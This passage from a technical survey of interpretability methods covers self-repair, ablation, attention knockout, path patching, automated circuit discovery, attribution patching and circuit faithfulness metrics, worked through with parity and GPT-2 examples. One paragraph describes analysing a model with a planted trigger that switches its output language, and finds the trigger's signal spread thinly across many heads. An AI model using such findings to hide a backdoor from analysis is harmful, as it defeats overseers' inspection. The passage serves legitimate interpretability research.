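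Some of that recovery came instead from late MLP layers, which in this model often lower the logit of the most likely token. They lower it less when an earlier attention layer stops promoting that token. At layer 23 of 32, this reduction accounted for almost all of the response. McGrath and colleagues use a small model to separate the two cases. Let the output be y = x + f, where x equals the input u in a normal run. If f = −x, y is 0 whether or not x is present. If f is normally 0 but becomes u when x is removed, y stays at u. Removing x has no total effect in either case, but only the second has a backup.

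*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studies single heads on ordinary text, whereas earlier work studied whole layers on factual prompts. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 directly and resampling it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

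The rest of the model compensated for the removal of many late heads across several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overcompensated, so removing a head that had been helping raised the correct token's logit. An average such as 70% can therefore be a poor guide to what happens on a particular input.

Rushing and Nanda attribute a substantial part of self-repair, possibly 30%, to normalisation. Before computing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. The output of a head that supports the likely answer often points in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the vector, and dividing by the smaller factor magnifies what remains. They checked one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The factor decreased on 91% of these tokens under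 resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. A head in the last layer can therefore appear to have a backup even when no component follows it.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda had thought unlikely. Suppose a head adds 3 to the correct logit and a later neuron always subtracts a third of whatever the head adds, so the net contribution is 2. Removing the head lowers the logit by 2 instead of 3, as if the neuron had repaired 1, but the neuron has only stopped subtracting. A single ablation cannot distinguish this from a backup that switches on.

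To distinguish them, Ahmad and colleagues removed the signal by degrees. Their models judged whether statements were true or false, and one or two neurons in each carried more than half of the total effect. The researchers set these neurons to values between those for a true statement and its false counterpart. On their scale, λ = 1 is the clean value, 0 is halfway and −1 is the value from the other statement. They then measured how much each later neuron, or other direction in activation space, contributed to the verdict and fitted a straight line:

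E(λ) = own + γλ

A negative γ means the later component opposes the signal in proportion to its strength. A backup that switched on when the signal was lost would instead stay flat at first and then rise.

Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 of the 81 later components had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the results at intermediate values reasonably well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the pattern, all with negative slopes.

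This is good evidence that some apparent repair is opposition that was already present, but weaker evidence that all of it is. Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose weights promoted or suppressed words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. They also acknowledge that another smooth curve could fit the data as well as a line.

Repair in GPT-2 XL appears to have more than one cause. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) ablated ten heads that retrieve information and measured 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.32 came from the end of existing suppression and 0.51 from a separate response to the ablation.

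Whatever the cause, ranking components by their total effect can place important ones too low. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if 70% of a component's effect is repaired, the other 30% is usually still visible. The 5% drop in GPT-2 small would be much easier to overlook. Comparing a component's direct and total effects can reveal the problem, as can repeating the search after removing the main components.

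*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses the second approach. It first ablated the three name movers in GPT-2 small, then ranked the remaining heads. On two sets of new prompts, this ranking separated known backups from other heads with scores of 0.94 and 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. As a control, the experiment was repeated with 16 other sets of three heads ablated first, chosen to do similar damage at a similar depth. Their average scores were about 0.40, so damage alone does not bring out the backups. Holding the normalisation fixed improved the separation to 0.98, so these backup heads are not just a side effect of normalisation, though it may produce some self-repair.

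### Spread-out signals and unchanged values

A patch can also have little effect because each component carries only a small part of the signal. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied an eight-billion-parameter model whose developers had planted a trigger, three Latin words that switch its output from English to French. Kulumba and colleagues restored the whole residual stream at the last token, layer by layer, and found that information about the trigger reaches that token in layers 3 to 7. But no head restored more than about 3% of the preference for French, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20% to 25%.

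A search for effects above 5% would have found no heads. When Kulumba and colleagues scrambled the trigger's nine tokens, the effects of all 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 were close to zero, so the small effects seen with the unscrambled trigger are unlikely to be noise.

Restoring MLP layers 5 to 30 one at a time gave negative scores, between −5% and −20%. Kulumba and colleagues attribute these scores to a mismatch between the restored layer and its corrupted surroundings, not to the layers suppressing French. Such a mismatch could also hide a small positive contribution.

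Sometimes the replacement is the same as the original. In parity, half of all random inputs are in the same state as the input under test, so patching a component that holds only the state changes nothing in half of the trials, which halves the component's average measured effect. With 60 equally likely states, this happens in only one trial in 60. Zhang and Li's transformer, trained on permutations of four objects, tracked only three classes, so it would happen in a third of the trials. Drawing replacements only from inputs that differ in the quantity the component represents avoids the problem, but it requires a guess about what that quantity is.

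Mean ablation similarly misses components whose output hardly varies, such as a head that always signals that the next token should be a state. Replacing that head's output with its average changes almost nothing, even if zero ablation would show that the model depends on the head.

### Cutting the route between two positions

Patching a head's output at one position replaces everything the head has brought there from other tokens. *Attention knockout* is more selective and tests whether one position needs to receive information from another. To stop a head from carrying information from position 2 to position 5, a researcher sets position 5's attention score for position 2 to minus infinity before the model converts scores into weights, which makes that weight zero. Researchers usually block attention between the two positions in every head of one or more layers, then score the answer as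 in patching.

Blocking a head's attention to one token increases its other attention weights, because they still have to sum to one. If a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three tokens, blocking the first changes the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. Those two tokens then contribute more to the head's output than they normally would, and part of the effect of blocking may come from this increase.

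*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses a related intervention that sets a head's attention weights to be equal across all positions up to the current one. The head can no longer attend to some positions more than others, but information can still flow through it from all of them. This intervention would have no effect on the head in the parity-counting circuit, because that head already attends evenly to all the inputs.

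Attention knockout can help distinguish updating from recounting. In a parity prompt that ends with the last written state, we can block the last position from attending to the first three inputs but not the fourth, which is the newest. A model that updates should still answer correctly, since it needs only the state at that position and the fourth input, while a model that recounts should fail. This test leaves the scratchpad correct, unlike the counterfactuals that change an input or a written state, although the altered attention may also be unusual for the model.

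Information from the inputs can also reach the last token indirectly. The earlier written states come after the inputs, so their positions could collect a count and pass it on. A model that recounts could then still answer correctly after the knockout, unless the knockout also blocks attention from the last position to those states. The block must cover every layer, because information that reaches the last position before the blocked layers stays in its residual stream.

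Ablation can also show when information reaches a token. Li and Janson replaced the attention output at the last token with trained constants in every layer after a chosen one, which stops any further information from reaching that token. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the resulting loss fell below 0.01 when the chosen layer was around 35. By that depth, the last position already held nearly everything the model needed from the earlier tokens for its prediction.

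## Joining components into a circuit

Patching and ablation give each component a score. To turn these scores into a circuit, researchers also need to find out which components pass information to which, and in what order, and choose a cut-off score for including a component. For example, two heads and an MLP layer in a parity model could all have high scores whether the later head passes on what the earlier head wrote or each head sends its own information straight to the MLP layer.

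A set of components can seem to do a task because of connections that nobody selected. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits for a copying task from five language models. They tested the circuits with only the selected connections and also with every outgoing connection of the selected components. Keeping every outgoing connection raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

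How many components to include in a circuit is partly a matter of judgement. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) built a circuit that tracks which box holds an object. They took 90 attention heads from a ranking with no clear cutoff, then removed 18 that contributed little.

### Tracing routes back from the answer

*Path patching* changes what one component sends to another while its other outputs stay the same. Wang and colleagues introduced it to find the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. To test the route from a head h to a receiver r, such as the query input of a later head, they ran the model four times:

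1. Run the counterfactual input and store every head's output.
2. Run the clean input and store the same outputs.
3. Run the clean input again, holding every head at its clean output except h, which gets its counterfactual output. Let the MLP layers and normalisation recompute, and record the value that r would take.
4. Run the clean input once more with r set to the recorded value. Let everything after r compute as usual, and measure the answer.

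Holding the other heads fixed in step 3 blocks any route from h to r that passes through another head. In step 4, the change in r can reach the answer by any route.

Wang and colleagues started with the logits as the receiver and worked backwards. They patched the path from each head to the logits, using counterfactual sentences with three random names, and identified the three name movers and the two heads that lower the correct name's logit.

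Wang and colleagues next asked what directs the name movers' attention. The name movers' values seemed only to copy the name at the attended position, and the correct name comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain much information about the task. They therefore tested the queries and found four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. These four depended mainly on their values, which came from four earlier heads at the name's second occurrence. Two of the earlier heads attend to the first occurrence and two to the token after it. The keys of the second pair depended on two heads that attend to the previous token. These results gave the order of the circuit from the previous-token heads to the logits and showed which connections between heads ran through keys, values or queries.

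If an MLP layer updates the state by combining the previous state with the new element, this version of path patching finds the heads that deliver those two inputs but not the layer itself. This is because step 3 recomputes the MLP layers, so a route from a head through an MLP layer to the logits counts as direct. Holding the MLP layers fixed as well, and testing them as senders and receivers, avoids this problem.

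Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of complete routes from input to output. Consider a model with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add their output to the residual stream:

y = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input reaches the output by four routes, so they give each route its own copy of the input:

y = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

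To test the claim that f₁ doesn't use the output of f₀, one sets x₃ to the counterfactual input and the other three copies to the clean input. If the claim is right, y stays the same. The average change in the output, divided by the change when all four copies are set to the counterfactual input, is the share of the effect that the claim does not explain.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried this on *induction heads*, which continue a repeated sequence. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", they help predict "athan". In the simplest account, an earlier head marks each token with the one before it, and the induction head finds the token that followed "N" last time and copies it. The researchers restricted two induction heads in a small attention-only model to the routes in this account. With only the queries, keys or values restricted, these routes explained between 49% and 64% of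 the heads' effect on the loss, but with all three restricted together, they explained only 28%. Adding routes through other first-layer heads raised this to 49%, so the simple account had the right heads but left out many of the routes between them.

Larger models have too many routes to test each one. At a single position in GPT-2 small, a route can pass through one of 12 heads or none in each layer, and through the MLP or around it. That gives 26 options per layer and 26¹², or about 10¹⁷, routes across the 12 layers. Most automated methods work with edges instead.

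### Removing edges one at a time

GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. Each head has three inputs (query, key and value), and each input can receive the token embedding and the output of all 13 components in every earlier layer. This gives 31,320 edges into heads. Another 1,014 lead into MLP layers, which also receive output from the heads in their own layer, and 157 lead to the logits. The total is 32,491, the same figure as in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024).

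*ACDC*, short for Automatic Circuit Discovery, tests these edges in sequence. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe it as follows:

1. Start with the whole graph, and order its nodes from output to input.
2. At each node, take one incoming edge and replace the activation it carries with the counterfactual one.
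3. Compute the KL divergence of the reduced graph's predictions from the full model's. If it has risen by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
4. Continue until every edge has had its turn.

ACDC tests each edge with all earlier removals still in place, so it can detect some interactions that patching one edge at a time would miss. It requires one forward pass per edge for every pair of prompts.

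One test used GPT-2 small and prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the next two digits should be above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. These edges covered all five types of component in the known circuit.

It was less reliable elsewhere. On the indirect-object task, it found the heads that lower the correct name's logit only when τ was very small, and not at all when it used the logit difference instead of KL divergence. In one experiment, the result depended on the order in which it tested a node's incoming edges. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, it did poorly when it replaced activations with counterfactual ones but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

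Compute is less of a constraint for the small models common in work on word problems. A four-layer transformer with four heads per layer has only 479 edges by the same count, so a researcher can test each one exactly.

### Estimating every edge at once

For larger models, *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) replaces these thousands of reruns with a gradient. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduced it. Let zᵤ be the output of component u on the clean input and z′ᵤ its output on the counterfactual one. The input to a later component v is a sum of earlier outputs, so patching the edge from u to v changes that input by z′ᵤ − zᵤ. If S is the score, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

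ΔS ≈ (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥS

where ∇ᵥS is the gradient of the score with respect to v's input on the clean run. One backward pass gives this gradient for every v. Together with two forward passes, one on each input, that is enough to estimate all 32,491 effects.

The estimate is exact when the response is linear. In the parity model, the logit difference is 6(a − 1), with a = 0 for state 0 and a = 2 for state 1. The gradient is 6 everywhere, so the estimated effect of changing a from 0 to 2 is 6 × 2 = 12, which equals the actual change in the logit difference.

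Now suppose the response levels off at both ends, as in 6 tanh(3(a − 1)). The same change shifts the logit difference by 11.9, from −5.97 to 5.97. But the gradient at a = 0 is only 0.18, so EAP estimates an effect of 0.36 and ranks a decisive edge near the bottom. EAP can also overestimate an effect if the response is steep at the clean value and levels off soon afterwards.

KL divergence causes a more general failure. The clean run's divergence from itself is zero, which is the minimum, so the gradient there is also zero and EAP scores every edge zero.

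Hanna and colleagues addressed this with *integrated gradients*, which average the gradient over inputs between the counterfactual x′ and the clean x:

ΔS ≈ (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥS(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

They found that m = 5 is enough in practice. In the tanh example, if blending the inputs moves a in equal steps, the five gradients are taken at a = 1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0, and the estimate is 11.8, close to the true 11.9.

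The blends mix token embeddings, so, as with added noise, the model runs on inputs it never normally receives. A variant blends the components' activations instead, but the compute it needs grows with the number of layers. Seth and colleagues describe another variant, EAP-GP, which replaces the straight line between the inputs with a path that adapts to the model's output. It needs about twice the compute.

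Across six tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that circuits from integrated gradients (EAP-IG) were at least as faithful to the full model as those from EAP. Exact patching sometimes did better than both. They aimed for circuits that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance with 1% to 2% of its edges (about 325 to 650). A greedy search gave more faithful circuits than taking the highest-scoring edges. They also removed any component without both an incoming and an outgoing edge, since it could not link the input to the answer.

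### Learning which edges to keep

Another family of methods trains a *mask*, with one number mᵤᵥ between 0 and 1 for each edge. The input to component v becomes

Σᵤ [ mᵤᵥ zᵤ + (1 − mᵤᵥ) z′ᵤ ]

where zᵤ is now u's output in the current, partly patched run. A value of 1 keeps the edge, and 0 replaces what it carries. The model's own weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the mask to keep the predictions close to the full model's and most of the mask near zero. Rounding the mask then gives the circuit. Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, works in this way.

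The table gives the cost of each method in GPT-2 small for one pair of prompts.

| Method | Passes through the model |
|---|---|
| Patching each component | 156 forward, plus 2 to store activations |
| Path patching every head to one receiver | 288 forward, plus 2 to store activations |
| Patching each edge, or ACDC | 32,491 forward, plus those that store activations |
| EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward |
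| EAP-IG with five steps | 6 forward, 5 backward |
| Learned mask | At least 1 forward and 1 backward per training step |

None of the automated methods handles redundancy well. If one head in a parity model updates the last state and another recounts the inputs, patching single edges misses both, because either head can produce the answer alone. ACDC removes whichever head it tests first and then has to keep the other. A mask also tends to keep only one, because a second head adds to the penalty without improving the predictions. Either circuit would work, but it would leave out one of the model's two ways of computing parity.

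### How the methods compare

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested discovery methods on the same models and prompts in the *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (MIB). They used four tasks: indirect object identification, two-number arithmetic, and two sets of multiple-choice questions. For each method, they built circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the edges up to all of them, and replaced everything outside each circuit with counterfactual activations. They then measured the fraction of the full model's logit difference that each circuit recovered, with the fully patched model at 0 and the full model at 1.

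Plotting f against circuit size gives two scores. The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the curve and rewards components that help the correct answer. The *circuit–model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and f = 1, so a perfect score is 0. CMD also penalises a circuit that does better than the model, for instance because it omits components that work against the correct answer.

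The table shows some of the CMD results. The last column comes from a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit. It gives the probability that a method ranks a random edge from that circuit above a random edge outside it, so higher is better and 0.5 is chance.

| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect objects | Llama-3.1 8B, arithmetic | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | Known circuit |
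|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| EAP on whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask (Li and Janson) | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.20 | 0.74 |

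EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average over both scores. Circuits of whole components did badly, probably because the benchmark counts each component as all of its outgoing edges. Surprisingly, exact edge patching did much worse on Qwen than the methods that approximate it. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap. They also point out that the effect of removing one edge can be a poor predictor of the effect of removing many at once.

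Small differences in CMD need careful interpretation. If a method's circuits recovered none of the model's performance with fewer than 2% of the edges and all of it with more, its exact CMD would be 0.02, even though researchers often want circuits with fewer than 2% of the edges. The benchmark also favours methods that use counterfactual activations to find circuits, because it evaluates circuits with those activations. Switching EAP to mean ablation raised its CMD on GPT-2 from 0.03 to 0.29.

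Later methods have improved on these results modestly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team averaged the scores of three EAP variants and an Edge Pruning run that started from EAP-IG's scores. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, this gave a CPR of 2.43, up from 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. On the multiple-choice task in Qwen, it gave a CMD of 0.04, against 0.05 for the best earlier method. Another team scored whole routes instead of edges, and its CMD on the indirect-object task was 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.57 in Qwen.

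A third team resampled the prompts and discarded edges whose effect kept changing sign. The resulting circuits matched or beat those from earlier methods on most of the tasks the team entered, but did worse on multiple choice in Llama, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. This filter could be harmful in state tracking. In parity, a head that promotes the last written state has an effect that changes sign with the new input, so the filter would probably discard the head even though it carries the state. None of the benchmark's tasks involves a sequence of updates, so its rankings may not apply to state tracking.

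### Keeping positions apart

The automated methods usually sum an edge's effect over all token positions. This works poorly for state tracking, because the same head may do different things at different positions. For example, a head that attends to the previous token might carry the running state at the fourth position and nothing useful at the second. A circuit built from these sums doesn't show where an update happens or which token the state comes from.

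*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies two errors caused by merging an edge's effects across positions. First, an important edge can disappear because its effects cancel, as when it has an effect of 5 at one position and −5 at another. Second, an edge with an effect of 1 at each of ten positions outranks an edge with an effect of 8 at a single position. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object task, allowing the cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, whereas using a different sample of prompts changed 3.9%. The second error had an effect similar in size to the first.

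Their method, *position-aware edge attribution patching* (PEAP), scores each edge separately at each position and adds edges between positions, which EAP lacks. To score what a head at position 5 receives from position 2, PEAP replaces the value or key at position 2, or the query that position 5 matches with that key. It recomputes the head's output with this change and multiplies the resulting difference by the gradient at that output. PEAP therefore calculates the change in attention exactly and uses the straight-line approximation only for the layers that follow.

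In GPT-2 small, a ten-token input has 324,910 edges within positions. Linking the positions adds another 23,760, three per head for each of 55 pairs of positions. Although the graph is larger, the circuits can be much smaller, because a position-blind circuit that includes an edge must include it at every position. On the year-completion task, PEAP matched the faithfulness of position-blind circuits with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

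Averaging over prompts then requires their positions to line up. Haklay and colleagues handle prompts of different lengths with a *schema*, which divides each prompt into labelled spans such as "subject" and "start year" and adds up the effects within each span. A schema for a word problem with a scratchpad could label the last written state and the new element, making prompts with four and forty inputs comparable. Putting all the earlier states in one span would be riskier, because effects within a span can still cancel out.

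### Circuits made of learned features

Even when a circuit of heads and MLP layers specifies positions, it doesn't show what information its edges carry. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes using *replacement models* to extend circuit discovery to learned features. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that approximates an activation h as a bias b plus a weighted sum of learned directions dᵢ, h ≈ b + Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ, and is trained to keep most of the weights aᵢ at zero. A *transcoder* uses a similar sparse sum to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer.

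Features could help researchers study state tracking because each state, or class of states, might have its own feature even when no state has its own neuron. They have looked for such features in models that play the board game Othello, for example.

An *attribution graph* shows how the active features affect one another on a single prompt. One common design replaces the MLP layers with transcoders and holds the attention weights and normalisation at their values on that prompt, which makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. At the same position, feature i adds aᵢ(dᵢ · eⱼ) directly to the input of a later feature j, where eⱼ is the vector that j applies to the residual stream. This calculation needs no gradient approximation, but it describes the replacement model, not the original. Extra nodes in the graph represent what the transcoders fail to reproduce.

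A graph for one prompt can leave out part of the update rule, as parity shows. Suppose feature s is 1 when the last state is 1, feature m is 1 when the new input is 1, and a third feature, c = max(0, s + m − 1), is 1 only when both are. The sum s + m − 2c then gives the correct next state in all four cases. On a prompt where s = 1 and m = 0, only s is active, so the graph has a single feature promoting the answer 1, as if the model copied the last state. The update rule can be seen only by comparing graphs for several prompts, including one where s and m are both active.

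Holding the attention weights fixed also leaves out how a head locates the token it reads from. The graph can show that a head brought the last written state to the final position, but in a model with a scratchpad, locating that state among the other tokens is a large part of the task.

So far there is also only weak evidence that learned features match a model's own variables better than its raw activations do. Mueller and colleagues tested this on the carry in two-digit addition, a small piece of state. They chose a set of units in the residual stream, replaced their values with those from another sum, and checked whether the answer changed as it would if only the carry had changed. In the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B, this worked 58% of the time with the stream's ordinary dimensions and 55% with features from a public sparse autoencoder. In Gemma-2 2B, the figures were 43% and 44%. Directions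 trained to represent the carry reached 65% in Llama but only 35% in Gemma.

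## Testing the whole circuit, and why several can pass

Measuring each component's effect separately doesn't establish that the components work together as a circuit, so researchers test the circuit as a whole. They ablate everything outside it and compare the result with the full model.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set out three criteria for this comparison. Let M be the full model and C the circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference in favour of the correct answer after ablating everything outside C. C \ K and M \ K are the circuit and the model without the components in a set K.

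- *Faithfulness*: |F(M) − F(C)| is small. The circuit does the task about as well as the model.
- *Completeness*: |F(M \ K) − F(C \ K)| is small for every K ⊆ C. The circuit and the model still match after losing the same components.
- *Minimality*: for every component v in C, there is some K ⊆ C \ {v} for which |F(C \ K) − F(C \ (K ∪ {v}))| is large. Every component matters, at least once certain others are gone.

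The earlier example of redundant heads, which a model combines as max(h1, h2), shows why faithfulness is not enough. Each head outputs 1 normally and 0 when ablated, and F is the model's output. For each circuit, the table gives the largest completeness gap over all choices of K and the minimality score of the least useful component. The third circuit includes a head h3 that does nothing.

| Circuit | Faithfulness gap | Completeness gap | Minimality score |
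|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h1 and h2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| h1, h2 and h3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit containing only h1 is faithful but incomplete. Removing h1 changes the circuit's output from 1 to 0, but the model still outputs 1 because it has h2. In a parity model that both updates and recounts, testing only for faithfulness would miss one of the two methods.

The minimality criterion includes the set K because each of two redundant heads seems unnecessary while the other is present. With h2 in K, removing h1 from the second circuit changes the output from 1 to 0.

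The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small did well on faithfulness. Its average logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, a recovery of 87%. Completeness was harder to establish because a circuit has too many subsets to test them all. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, and found only small gaps. They then searched greedily for the subsets with the largest gaps and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues usually could not explain them. All the circuit's components passed the minimality test, though some contributed as little as 1% of the logit difference.

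They also tested a smaller circuit without the backup name movers or the heads that oppose the correct name. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so by this measure it did better than the fuller circuit. The two omissions may have offset each other, since leaving out the opposing heads raises the logit difference and leaving out the backups lowers it. Tests that removed random subsets of heads or whole classes of heads were enough to show that the smaller circuit was incomplete.

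### Random circuits and new prompts

A faithfulness score needs a baseline. A circuit that always outputs 0 agrees with a perfect parity model half the time, whereas a constant answer in A5 agrees only one time in 60. A common baseline is a random circuit of the same size, which is easy to beat because most of its edges have nothing to do with the task. A baseline that keeps part of the circuit and replaces the rest with random edges is harder to beat.

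Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested the published indirect-object circuit this way. Their version has 963 edges and gave the same answer as the full model on 99.0% of new prompts. Average agreement fell to 94.7% with 5% of the edges replaced, 66.2% with a fifth replaced, and 53.0% with half replaced, which is close to the 50% expected from picking one of the two names at random. The original circuit is clearly better than chance, but replacing a single edge left agreement at 98.96%, so a high score doesn't show that every edge belongs.

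A circuit should be tested on different prompts from those used to find it, since a search can pick edges that happen to help only on its own prompts. Testing on new prompts from the same generator can detect this overfitting, but it doesn't show whether the circuit works on other versions of the task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested this on GPT-2. It used EAP to find two circuits, each with 5% of the edges, one from sentences that mention the repeated name first and the other from sentences that mention the other name first. Both circuits scored higher on sentences with the repeated name first (0.12 and 0.20) than on the other kind (−0.25 and −0.12). All four scores are poor, but they depended more on the test sentences than on the discovery sentences, and an average over both kinds of test sentence would hide this.

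A good account of a circuit should also predict when the full model fails. Wang and colleagues had concluded that GPT-2 small finds the recipient by detecting which name occurs twice. To test this, they added a sentence that repeated the recipient's name as well. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the other name again instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

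For parity, the obvious tests are longer sequences and unusual numbers of ones, where trained transformers often fail. A faithful circuit should make the same mistakes as the model on these inputs. A circuit that gives the correct parity where the model doesn't is a worse explanation of the model, even though it computes parity more accurately.

### The ablation changes the score

Testing a circuit requires replacing the rest of the model, which involves the same choices as ablating a single component. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then varied the procedure for the indirect-object circuit. The original figure of 87% came from mean ablation of whole components, applied separately at each token position.

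| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole components | Higher, with a median well over 100% when positions are kept separate |
| Replace values with ones from another prompt instead of the mean | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position instead of specific ones | Lower |
| Use more prompts to compute the mean | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

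The last change, whether to average before or after computing percentages, can change the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, a score of 100%. Computing a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Neither score adequately describes the circuit's error of 1 on both prompts. Percentages also become extreme when the model's logit difference is near zero, and Miller and colleagues saw some in the tens of thousands. They recommend reporting worst-case as well as average performance.

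If researchers specify a circuit by its edges, they should ablate edges, and if they specify token positions, they should test those positions. There is no single right choice of replacement value, because that choice partly defines the task. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program that calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens. Replacing this edge's values with those from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same, but setting them to zero erases the positions and breaks the model.

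That edge explains why ACDC had recovered compiled circuits perfectly with zeros but did poorly with counterfactual activations. The answer key included every edge that the model needs under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used a key that matched the resampling, ACDC and two other methods all recovered the circuit perfectly.

The same thing could happen with a scratchpad. Suppose a head finds the last written state by its position. If all prompts have the same length, resampling preserves the position information, and a discovery method will leave out the edges that carry it. The circuit would then explain how the model combines the state with the new element, but not how it finds the state.

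### When the worse circuit gets the better score

An ablation can also rank two circuits in the wrong order. The earlier formula for the next parity state was s + m − 2c, where s is the last state and m is the new input, but here c = max(0, s + m − b). A separate head supplies b, which is always 1. Resampling leaves b at 1, so a circuit that omits only that head matches the model exactly.

Zero ablation sets b to 0, so the circuit outputs −(s + m), which is wrong whenever s and m differ. A second circuit of the same size only copies s, and its remaining edges are irrelevant. If an output o becomes a logit difference of 6(2o − 1) in favour of state 1, the average KL divergence from the full model under zero ablation is about 9.0 for the first circuit and 3.0 for the copying circuit. The copying circuit scores better even though it leaves out the update rule.

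Geng and colleagues call the cause *context distortion*. The components in a circuit still take input from the rest of the model, and ablation changes that input. To measure how often this leads to a wrong ranking, they compared pairs of circuits of the same size. They computed faithfulness for each circuit S on 100 prompts as

F(S) = −E[ D(P_M ‖ P_S) ]

where P_M and P_S are the output distributions of the model and the circuit, and D is the KL divergence. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often each circuit's top answer matched the model's. They called a pair *misranked* if the circuit with the higher faithfulness had the lower held-out agreement. The exception was the year-completion task, Greater-Than, where they counted how often the predicted year was late enough.

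Geng and colleagues first made circuits by swapping random parts of published ones, so that no discovery method could influence the results. In the four tasks taken from earlier work on trained language models, resampling misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of pairs of circuits. Zero ablation raised the figure for Greater-Than from 4.4% to 53.4%, which is no better than chance. In those pairs, the circuit with the better score was 25.5 percentage points less accurate on average. But zero ablation is not always the worst choice. When they compared the published indirect-object circuit with edited versions, zero ablation misranked only 3.9% of pairs, while mean ablation misranked 33.9%.

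They then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task, with different prompts each time, and compared the circuits each method produced. The next table shows the percentage of misranked pairs for the four language-model tasks. Edge-SP is a learned-mask method. The last column gives the average held-out performance lost, in percentage points, in a misranked pair under resampling.

| Method | Resampling | Mean | Zero | Loss under resampling |
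|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 | 1.8 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 | 1.1 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 | 0.9 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 | 2.0 |

Changing the score did not help much. Across all four methods, resampling misranked 18.0% of pairs with KL divergence as the score, 16.4% with logit difference and 17.6% with difference in probability.

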